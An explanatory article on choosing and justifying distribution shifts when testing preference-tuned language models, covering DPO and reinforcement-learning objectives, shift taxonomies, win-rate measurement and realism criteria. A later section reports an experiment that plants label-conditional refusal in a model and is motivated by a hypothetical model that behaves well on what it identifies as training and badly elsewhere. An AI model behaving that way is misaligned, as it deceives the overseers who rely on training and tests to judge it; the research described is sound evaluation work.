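# Choosing and justifying distribution shifts in robustness evaluations of preference-tuned language models

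## What preference tuning trains on and what can differ at test time

A preference-tuned language model is trained on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Most chat assistants go through some version of this training, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A robustness evaluation tests whether what the model learned from those judgements still holds when the test data differ from the training data. The test data may involve new topics, new responses to compare, or new ideas of what makes an answer good. This difference is called a distribution shift. The training data come from the source distribution, and the test data come from the target distribution.

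Evaluators have to choose the target distribution, and two evaluations that are both called "out-of-distribution tests" can change quite different things.

### From pretraining to a tuned policy

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect good example responses, and the model learns to imitate them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next step, in which the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt $x$ and a human labeller marks the better one. The result is a dataset of preference pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$.

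Learning from these pairs takes an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. The labeller chooses the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two.

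From here developers can take either of two routes. One is to fit a reward model, usually the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model against those scores. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and think of it as a distribution over responses to each prompt. Its objective is

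$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards responses that the reward model scores highly. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies, which grows as their responses become less alike, scaled by $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore already includes a precaution against distribution shift.

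Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two ways to do this reinforcement learning. Both score responses that the policy has just written. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, so it does not need the separate value network that PPO trains.

The other route skips the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry only uses differences between two responses to one prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

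$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, more than that of the dispreferred one. Each update gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

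*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares DPO, PPO and GRPO with two relatives of DPO, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO uses no reference policy and adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the preferred response. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset and never score new responses from the policy being trained.

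### One comparison, three factors

Write one training example as a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $s$ that records which response won. Its probability splits into three factors:

$$p(x, y_1, y_2, s) = p(x)\; p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\; p(s\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

The factors have separate origins. Whoever collected the prompts determined $p(x)$, the models or people who wrote the responses determined $p(y_1,y_2\mid x)$, and the judges determined the label factor. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) formally define the data as this product, with both responses drawn independently from the SFT policy and the label drawn from a Bradley-Terry model. Jian and Yang (2026) factor a comparison the same way in *TPO*.

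Each kind of shift changes one factor. Under a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different $p(x)$. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, created one by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. Under a response shift, the prompt distribution stays the same but the responses come from a different source. Lin and colleagues created one by having a Llama 3 model write new responses to the validation prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A preference shift changes only the label factor, so the same pair of responses would get a different ranking. Xu and colleagues point to this kind of shift when they note that users in different regions or demographic groups may want different things from the same model.

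Researchers disagree about which factor deserves attention. Jian and Yang build robustness to changes in the prompts and labels but keep the responses fixed because, they argue, an offline dataset has fixed response pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only the label factor, arguing that uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as data accumulate, whereas human disagreement does not. Both choices are defensible for a training method but poorly suited to evaluation. Collecting another million Reddit posts reduces uncertainty about Reddit posts but not about legal contracts. A deployed policy also generates its own responses, which are not limited to those in the dataset.

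Older machine-learning work has terms for three kinds of distribution shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a classifier that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$, the chance of pneumonia given an X-ray, stays the same. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so $p(y)$ changes, but $p(x\mid y)$, what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, does not. In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) illustrates concept shift with lung patterns that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

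Preference shift is concept shift, but whether response shift is covariate shift depends on the model. A reward model takes the prompt and the responses as input, so prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shift. A policy takes only the prompt as input, so only prompt shift is covariate shift.

Label shift has almost no counterpart in pairwise data, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Shuffling the order makes the first response win half the time in any dataset, while the usual DPO format always puts the preferred response first, which makes the label constant. KTO is an exception, since the share of responses marked desirable can differ between two datasets. The term can also mislead, because *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a widely used taxonomy of generalisation studies, uses "label shift" for a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which other authors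 call concept shift.

### Why a new prompt rarely comes alone

In principle, $p(x)$ can change by itself. If a test replaces forum posts with news articles but keeps the same model writing the responses and the same people judging them, the two conditional factors remain the same functions. But the test evaluates those functions on different inputs. The overall distribution of responses changes because the model is now summarizing news, and the judges apply standards that the source data may never have recorded, such as whether a summary may omit who said what.

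In practice the functions usually change as well, because a second dataset comes with its own prompts, response writers and judges. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on five others, and they rightly call the result a mixture of shifts. To test prompt shift separately, they chose Reddit and news subsets that the same labellers had annotated, so the judges stayed the same. Karouzos and colleagues moved from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks. Both forums use a question-and-answer format, but cooks write the answers in the second, and presumably a different crowd decides which answer is better.

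Even the wording of the test can change. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their Reddit summarisers on news articles, they had to change "forum post" to "news article" in the automatic judge's otherwise identical instructions. The edit is harmless, but it means that the text defining a good summary was not identical in source and target.

Text classifiers have a mild form of the problem. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that genres differ in style, syntax and vocabulary all at once. A sentiment classifier only has to label the text it receives, but a preference-tuned model has to write text that someone then judges. A change of genre can therefore also affect what the model writes and how the judge rates it.

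### Out of distribution relative to which stage?

A classifier trained from scratch has one training distribution, which a test set either matches or does not, but a preference-tuned model has several. The summarisation experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, which tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, illustrates this.

| Stage | Data at that stage | Are the news articles new to it? |
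|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large general body of text | Possibly not: news is common on the web |
| SFT | Human-written summaries of Reddit posts | Yes |
| Preference data | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, written by a different but similar SFT model | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts (PPO only) | Further Reddit posts without labels | Yes |

So the news articles are out of distribution for every training stage after pretraining, but may be entirely in distribution for pretraining itself. A good score on them could mean that the preference for clear summaries carried over from forum posts to news, or that the base model could already summarise news and tuning did not impair that ability. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

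Evaluators cannot always check whether test material was in a model's pretraining data. Lin and colleagues list as a limitation that their models' pretraining data are not public, and the 2022 taxonomy warned that it is hard to tell whether test material is new to a large model whose training data are closed.

The later stages are easier to control, and developers can deliberately train them on different distributions, so a claim that a test is out of distribution means little unless it names the stage. Karouzos and colleagues trained some models with SFT on the target domain and then preference tuning on the source, which made the target prompts in distribution for the first stage and out of distribution for the second. The source data in the table also differ slightly between methods, because PPO used extra Reddit prompts that DPO never received, although both would naturally be described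 as "trained on Reddit TL;DR".

### The policy makes its own shift

Preference tuning changes which responses a policy writes, so unlike training a classifier to read X-rays, it can shift the distribution of the model's own data, even without an evaluator or new prompts. Xu and colleagues call a mismatch between the policy under training and the policy that wrote the data endogenous shift. They distinguish it from exogenous shift, such as drift in users' preferences.

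Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put this into formulas for the reward-model route. The reward model learns from prompts in the labelling set and responses from the reference policy, a distribution they write as $\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Its scores then have to serve on $\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: the prompts of the evaluation, with responses from the tuned policy. They prove that the resulting error in the policy's expected reward is at most

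$$C(\theta)\,\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{train}}}, \qquad C(\theta) \le C_{\mathrm{prompt}} \cdot C_{\mathrm{pol}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution and $C(\theta)$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from it. The second inequality splits the movement into a part due to prompts and a part due to the policy. The two multiply, so a policy that has drifted a long way has less margin for unfamiliar prompts.

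Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and tuning reverses those probabilities. The policy part for that prompt is then $\sqrt{0.1\times 9^2 + 0.9\times(1/9)^2}$, or about 2.8, so a typical reward error of 0.05 could turn into an error of up to 0.14 in the expected reward. The actual error may be smaller, since the reward model may happen to be accurate on the response that became common. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that $L_{\mathrm{train}}$ is typically not observable from pairwise labels, so the bound is more useful for seeing how its parts combine than for computing a value.

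DPO has no separate reward model that could give wrong scores, but its preference pairs also come from an earlier policy, often not the one being trained. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue data because an unknown model had written the responses. They fine-tuned a substitute reference model on the preferred responses, partly to reduce the mismatch with the model that wrote them.

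Even on source prompts, a tuned policy produces responses that differ from those in its preference data. The "in-distribution" baseline score therefore already includes a response shift, and the size of that shift depends on the training method and on $\beta$.

### Win rate, judge and gap

Evaluators usually score a policy by having it respond to each test prompt and having a judge compare its response with a reference response, such as a human-written summary. The judge is often a language model used in place of human raters, called an LLM judge. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response. The generalisation gap is the win rate on the source minus the win rate on the target.

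A hypothetical summariser is preference-tuned on forum posts. On 200 new forum posts, the judge prefers its summary to the human one 130 times, a win rate of 65%. On 200 news articles, it wins 94 times, or 47%. The generalisation gap is 18 percentage points.

That number comes from comparisons against two different sets of reference summaries. Forum users wrote the forum summaries and journalists wrote the news summaries, which may be harder to beat. A gap can exist before any tuning. Karouzos and colleagues measured a 29-point gap between Reddit and news summaries for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The gap can also be negative when the target's references are weak or its prompts are easy.

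Average reward is not comparable across prompt distributions, even though it requires no opponent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Preference data therefore cannot determine whether a typical news article should score higher or lower than a typical forum post, and a fall in average reward from one to the other may reflect only that arbitrary offset. Win rates, and a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response, avoid this problem because they compare responses to the same prompt.

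Preference judgments depend on the judge's instructions. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries under two sets of instructions. GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the instructions also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. Adding one criterion reversed GPT-4's overall preference, even though the models and the task were the same. Of the three factors, the judge's instructions are part of $p(s\mid x,y_1,y_2)$, so an evaluator who rewrites them between source and target introduces a preference shift, whether or not they intend to.

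## Deciding what the robustness test has to show

The hypothetical summariser won 65% of its comparisons on forum posts and 47% on news articles. An editor deciding whether to use it for news would probably reject it because of the 47%. A researcher comparing training methods would first need results from a second summariser. If that one fell from 65% to 30%, the original would look robust. Someone who suspects that the summariser only learned to write long summaries would learn little from either figure, since news articles differ from forum posts in too many other ways. Evaluators therefore need to decide which claim they are testing before they choose the shift.

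### Five claims

Most robustness tests are meant to support one of five claims. In the table, a pass means the model does well under the shift, or method A beats method B.

| Claim | Shift it needs | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will hold up in a named use | The prompts and judging standards of that use | Using this model there, for as long as the use stays the same | Keeping this model out of that use |
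| Method A is more robust than method B | The same shift for both methods, and preferably several shifts | An advantage for A on shifts of the kind tested | No advantage for A on those shifts |
| The model learned the intended task | A shift under which the intended rule and a suspected shortcut give different answers | Ruling out that shortcut | The model did not follow the intended rule, provided it was able to |
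| Performance stays above a floor under the worst plausible shift | A stated set of plausible shifts and a search for the worst one | The floor, as far as the search went | Rejecting the floor, even on one confirmed case |
| A certain failure can occur at all | Any shift that might bring it out, however artificial | Almost nothing | The failure is possible, at an unknown frequency |

For a named use, the score on the target matters more than the gap. The editor doesn't need to care about forum posts if the summariser does well enough on the newsroom's own articles. But the sample of articles has to be large enough to show whether it does. With 200 articles, a measured win rate of 47% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 54%, so an editor who required 50% couldn't tell whether the model had failed. Some uses may be so close to the training data that the model barely has to generalise.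 Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, ask researchers who believe this about their own setup to say so and explain why.

A comparison of methods is a claim about training procedures. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish evaluating a procedure from evaluating a model instance, which is one fixed set of parameters. Training with a different random seed produces a model with a somewhat different gap, so the evaluator needs several runs of each method, all from the same base model and with the same judge. The evaluator also has to define "more robust" in advance. If method A falls from 70% to 60% and method B from 55% to 50%, B has the smaller gap, but A is better on both distributions. The shift need not match any particular use, but its severity matters because the test cannot separate the methods if both collapse or neither loses anything.

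Testing whether a model has learned the intended task takes more control over the test data. Hupkes and colleagues describe a case from natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models could often get the label right by reading only the second sentence, because negation was correlated with contradiction in the training data. A larger sample of the same data would have contained the same correlation. Preference data can contain the same kind of shortcut. If labellers usually preferred the longer of two summaries, a reward model could score length and still agree with them most of the time. Test pairs in which the shorter summary is better would expose this, whether or not such pairs are common in practice. Passing this test would rule out length as the explanation, but not other shortcuts.

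The fourth claim is the hardest to support. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of plausible target distributions, $S(Q)$ the model's true score on one of them, and $c$ the floor. The claim is

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} S(Q) \ge c$$

An evaluator can only test some subset $\mathcal{T}$ of $\mathcal{Q}$, and the minimum over a subset is never lower than the minimum over the whole set. A model can therefore pass every tested shift and still fall below the floor on an untested one. One failure is enough to refute the floor, provided it isn't due to chance. If an evaluator tests 20 targets with 200 prompts each, and the true win rate is 50% on all of them, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 43%. Retesting the worst target on a fresh sample guards against mistaking such a result for a real failure. Averages can also hide a failure. If 90% of prompts come from users for whom the model wins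 60% of the time and 10% from users for whom it wins 20%, the overall win rate is 56%. Hupkes and colleagues mention worst-group accuracy as a way to catch this for demographic groups.

The fifth claim needs the least evidence, since a single example proves it. It is also the only one of the five for which realism hardly matters.

### The Hupkes taxonomy and its evaluation card

A claim tells the evaluator what kind of shift to look for. Other people also need to know what shift the evaluator ended up with, and Hupkes and colleagues built a taxonomy for describing it. It has five axes, and their evaluation card turns these into a form that authors can print in a paper, with a separate mark for each experiment. A blank card looks like this:

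| Axis | Values to choose from | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | | |
| Generalisation type | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | | |
| Shift type | Covariate, label, full, assumed | | |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring, partitioned natural, generated (one side), fully generated (both sides) | | |
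| Shift locus | Between training and test data, between finetuning data and its test data, between pretraining and later training, between pretraining and test data | | |

**Motivation.** A practical study examines where people can use a model, or which changes improve its performance. A cognitive study tests whether a model generalises like a human, or uses models to learn about human language. An intrinsic study tests whether the model learned the task the way its developers intended, and a fairness study examines how well it serves different groups of people. The five claims do not correspond one-to-one with these four motivations. A deployment decision and a comparison of methods both count as practical, and a demonstration that a failure is possible does not clearly fit any of the four. GenBench, the project behind the taxonomy, registers only one motivation per experiment, so it helps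 to state the claim in a sentence next to the card.

**Generalisation type.** Compositional generalisation means recombining familiar elements to handle a new input, and structural generalisation means coping with unfamiliar grammatical forms. The next three types are self-explanatory. "Robustness" is used more narrowly here than usual, to mean that a model ignores accidental patterns in its training data, such as the negation giveaway. Testing a summariser on news after training it on Reddit would go under "across domains".

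A preference shift belongs to the "label" type, which here means concept shift. In a full shift, the inputs and the labelling rule both change. An assumed shift is one that researchers assert without checking how the test data relate to the training data.

Evaluators should decide how to treat label shift before running any tests. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same example has one correct label in training and another in the test, it is unclear which answer counts as good generalisation. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Researchers usually respond by training the model further or by adding the missing context to the input, which turns the label shift into a covariate shift. Preferences raise the same problem. A policy tuned on feedback from people who like thorough answers will disappoint people who like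 short ones, but that is hardly a failure to learn the task unless the prompt indicates who is asking.

The **shift source** axis describes how much control the experimenter had over the data. A naturally occurring shift is a difference between two existing collections, such as Reddit posts and news articles. In a partitioned natural shift, the experimenter splits one real collection along an unusual dimension, for instance by putting all the long sentences in the test set. In a generated shift, the experimenter designs one of the two datasets and uses real data for the other, while in a fully generated shift, the experimenter designs both.

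Three simpler terms are useful alongside these four values. A natural shift already exists between data sources, and a constructed shift is one the experimenter made, including by partitioning data. A constructed shift is contrived if the experimenter does not claim that it occurs when the model is used.

The last axis, **shift locus**, identifies the two stages between which the data change, and therefore which part of the pipeline the test examines. The card has only one finetuning stage, but preference-tuned models usually go through several. Hupkes and colleagues expected pipelines to grow and say the taxonomy extends to any number of stages, so evaluators can name the stage they mean. They will also have to add who wrote the responses and who judged them, because the card has no row for either.

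The taxonomy does not record the size of a shift, which Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, since two covariate shifts can differ greatly in difficulty. The GenBench workshop later asked for some of this information separately. Benchmark submissions had to include a card and also discuss how the authors measured the shift or the generalisation.

### What 619 experiments tested

To see what researchers do in practice, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for titles and abstracts containing "generalisation", "generalise" or their American spellings. They kept 449 papers, which contained 619 experiments. One annotator labelled each paper on all five axes, a second checked the labels, and a third settled remaining disagreements. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023),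 covers more than 700 experiments.

The preprint's 619 studies were unevenly distributed on every axis. Practical motivations were by far the most common, and fairness accounted for 3%, although the keyword search may have missed some fairness studies. Over 30% of the studies tested generalisation across domains. The great majority considered covariate shift. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Most examined a shift at only one stage of the pipeline, even when the model had gone through several.

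Assumed shifts became more common over the five years before the review. They occurred mostly where researchers tested a pretrained model without further training. Hupkes and colleagues attribute the increase to huge training corpora that outsiders often cannot inspect, and they consider it a step in the wrong direction.

Researchers mostly tested compositional generalisation on fully generated data, but they hardly ever used such data to test robustness or generalisation across tasks and languages. Very few studies compared sources of shift to check whether results on generated data predict results on natural data. As an example of such a comparison, the review cites Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, who examined whether improvements on SCAN, an artificial language of simple commands, carried over to machine translation.

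More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used partitioned or fully generated data. Hupkes and colleagues see this as an apparent mismatch and ask how much such a study can reveal about a model in real use. The criticism is fair when a study makes a claim about a specific use. But their practical category also includes studies of which modelling changes help, and a controlled split can be a sensible way to compare two methods. Using such data in a practical study is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but authors should explain why they chose it.

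The preprint predates DPO, so these percentages do not describe current evaluations of preference-tuned models.

### When a contrived shift is the right choice

A contrived shift can be better than a natural one for showing that a failure is possible, because it lets the experimenter remove competing explanations. But nobody should decide where to deploy a model based on a contrived shift. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used an extremely contrived shift in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of identical multiple-choice questions. The label has no bearing on the right answer, and no user would type it.

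The experiment used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, two characters who introduce themselves by name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The training set combined each of 375 questions with both labels and both characters, which makes 1,500 transcripts. After SFT, the model spoke as each character about half the time, whichever label it received.

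Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with GRPO to train the model on 480 prompts, all with label A. Correct answers earned a reward regardless of the name. Averaged over five runs, accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead reversed the pattern. Since the questions are the same under both labels, harder questions or missing knowledge cannot explain the drop. The original Gemma model already scored 65.1%, so the gain under A was not new knowledge either.

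Accuracy under A did not double when Alice's share of the responses rose from half to all, though one might expect it to. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy on the model's most probable output, which magnified small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs in proportion to their probability, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

### Why training selects one policy

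The explanation treats the model as a mixture of $N$ policies, each of which behaves in its own way on each kind of prompt:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y\mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\eta_i)}{\exp(\eta_1) + \dots + \exp(\eta_N)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of responses that come from policy $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the adjustable number behind that share. Let $r_i$ be policy $i$'s average reward on the training prompts and $\bar R = \sum_k w_k r_k$ the average reward of the whole mixture. If training changes only the shares, gradient ascent on the reward gives

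$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

A policy's share of the mixture, $\eta$, grows when the policy earns more than the current average and shrinks when it earns less. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns nothing because he refuses, and each has half the mixture. The average is 0.3, so Alice's share rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and Bob's falls at the same rate. As Alice's share grows, the average approaches 0.6, and Bob's share keeps falling because he still earns less than the average. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in general, the share of every policy that earns less than the maximum tends to zero. In this example, accuracy under label B is 0.6 times Bob's share, so it also tends to zero, even though training never used a prompt with label B.

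They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with a larger share, the ratio of the larger share to the smaller keeps growing. Whether the smaller share eventually vanishes remains an open question. This matters to evaluators because two policies can do equally well on the source while only one of them works on the target. The training reward does not favour the one that works, so the outcome depends on the initial mixture.

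The proof keeps the component policies fixed, but real training can change any parameter in the network, so the experiment has to show that the language model behaves roughly like the idealised mixture. The experiment uses the names to show this. During training on label A, the share of responses from Alice rose to nearly 100%, as the theory predicts. The reward in the equations could also be a reward model's score, but Barzdukas and colleagues tested only rewards for correct answers, so their result is not a demonstration about DPO, or even about reinforcement learning from preferences.

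### Changing the setup

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and in less artificial forms. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Variation | Distribution used for training | Other distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original setup | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0 |
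| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0 |
| A wrong letter in place of a refusal | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Reasoning in English or Chinese in place of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |
| Two different question sets, no labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0 |

The experiment in the last row addresses the objection that the model was only responding to the literal label. Alice answered questions from ARC-Easy, the benchmark used in the original setup, and refused those from RACE-Middle, a reading-comprehension benchmark, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on RACE-Middle alone doubled accuracy there and reduced it to zero on ARC-Easy. The model had been able to answer ARC-Easy questions before this training, since after SFT it got 72.9% of them right when the experimenters made it respond as Alice.

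Barzdukas and colleagues conclude only that the effect does not depend on the label strings, since the two question sets differ in content and format and the model can still tell them apart. The ablation also no longer uses the identical questions that made the original so persuasive. I expect most natural shifts to involve the same trade-off, because more realistic material leaves more possible explanations for a result.

 

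Two larger versions use the same method. The first replaced Alice and Bob with six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels. Training on three of the labels raised accuracy under those to roughly 60% and reduced it to zero under the other three. In the second version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 fixed the failures for each year in turn. Accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout, which the design guaranteed because every policy in the mixture refused questions from 2027. The experiment still shows that a model can pass a test on the newest data after every update and fail on the next year's data each time.

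### What the construction leaves open

Barzdukas and colleagues installed both behaviours in the model, so the refusals they found were partly a product of their own setup. But the model answered 40% of the label B questions correctly before reinforcement learning and none afterwards, so the successful training on label A caused the collapse on label B. This shows that training that improves a model on a task can ruin its performance on the same task under a different label.

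The experiments do not address whether ordinary pretraining and SFT ever produce such a mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues describe them as small and synthetic, and do not expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. They report that they could relax the artificial features one at a time but found it difficult to relax them all together. They were motivated by a hypothetical model that behaves well on tasks it identifies as training and badly on the rest, but they do not claim that their own models work the same way internally. They present the results as an existence proof that a model can succeed in training and still fail systematically elsewhere, and leave the likelihood of such failures to future work.

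The construction can also be used to check robustness tests, without any claim about how likely such failures are. The experimenters know which failure they planted, so an evaluator can run a proposed test on one of these models and see whether it finds that failure. A test that misses a planted drop from 40% to zero is unlikely to catch a subtler one in a model that nobody has tampered with.

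## Judging whether a shift is realistic

The labels in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues are plainly unrealistic, but most shifts are harder to judge. For example, evaluators may disagree about whether a test is realistic if real people wrote every prompt in it but none of those people would use the product.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, divides realism into three parts that can vary independently. Data are realistic if an application could plausibly collect them. A task and its metric are realistic if a good score means success in the application. Ecologists who set up cameras in a forest want to know how many animals live there, so naming the species in each photo is a useful task but only approximates their goal. A split is realistic if training and test data could differ in that way after deployment.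 The paper's example of a less realistic split is a pedestrian detector trained on daytime photos and tested only on night photos. The data and task are realistic, but anyone who seriously wanted such a detector would include night photos in its training data.

For a preference-tuned model, an evaluator can turn this into five questions:

1. Who would send these prompts, and to what product?
2. How often does the change occur there?
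3. Is the task still well defined, so that competent people can judge the responses?
4. Is the change about as large as the changes that use normally brings?
5. Did the evaluator choose the target without looking at which method it favours?

Naming the intended users commits the evaluator to a specific claim, because a shift can be realistic for some users and not for others. Koh and colleagues point out that images from state-of-the-art equipment are realistic for a well-equipped hospital but not necessarily for a clinic with older machines. Similarly, a shift from Reddit posts to news articles is realistic for a newsroom that plans to use a summariser tuned on Reddit, but for few others.

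Frequency matters because most uses mix several kinds of prompt, and a shift usually changes the mixture. If prompts of kind $d$ make up a share $q_d$ of the total and the model's win rate on them is $S_d$, its overall win rate is

$$S = \sum_d q_d\, S_d$$

A kind of prompt that makes up 2% of the total can lower $S$ by at most two percentage points. Koh and colleagues also distinguish kinds that are absent from the training data from kinds that are only rare in it. New hospitals are often absent because patient data are expensive to collect, while minority groups are often present in small numbers. An evaluator who deletes a topic from the training data to test on it may be repeating the mistake in the pedestrian detector example.

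### Can people still do the task?

A drop in a model's score is hard to interpret if people can't do the task on the target data either. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) checked this with new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Across many models, F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human performance fell little or not at all, so unanswerable questions can't explain the models' losses.

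Preference data need a different check, since a comparison has no reference answer. The evaluator can have two raters from the same pool judge the same pairs independently. If they agree on a share $p$ of the pairs, the expected accuracy of any reward model on a single rater's labels is at most

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 80% of the time, a reward model's accuracy can reach at most 89%, and if they agree 60% of the time, at most 72%. Accuracy could therefore fall by about 16 points merely because raters disagree more on the target data.

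The model also needs some chance of succeeding. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that evaluators have to restrict both the type and the degree of shift, because no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Koh and colleagues left out a genomics dataset because their models couldn't fit all the cell types at once, even when the training data included every one.

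Judging whether the size of a change is realistic requires data on how much inputs have varied in the past. If refund questions normally make up between 15% and 25% of a support queue, a test set of only refund questions is a much larger change than the assistant is likely to meet. Small changes can also combine. On a WILDS dataset of satellite images, the performance gap between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years than the training images, so an evaluation that changed only the region would have missed it.

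### How WILDS and BOSS chose their data

Koh and colleagues set three requirements for each shift in WILDS. It had to come from a real application, and they chose the splits and metrics with experts in that field. It had to be solvable in principle, so each training set covers several hospitals, users or regions and records which one each example came from. It also had to cause a large drop in performance. In tumour detection, for example, average accuracy was 93.2% on the hospitals in the training data and 70.3% on a new one. A classifier of toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% for the demographic group on which it was least accurate.

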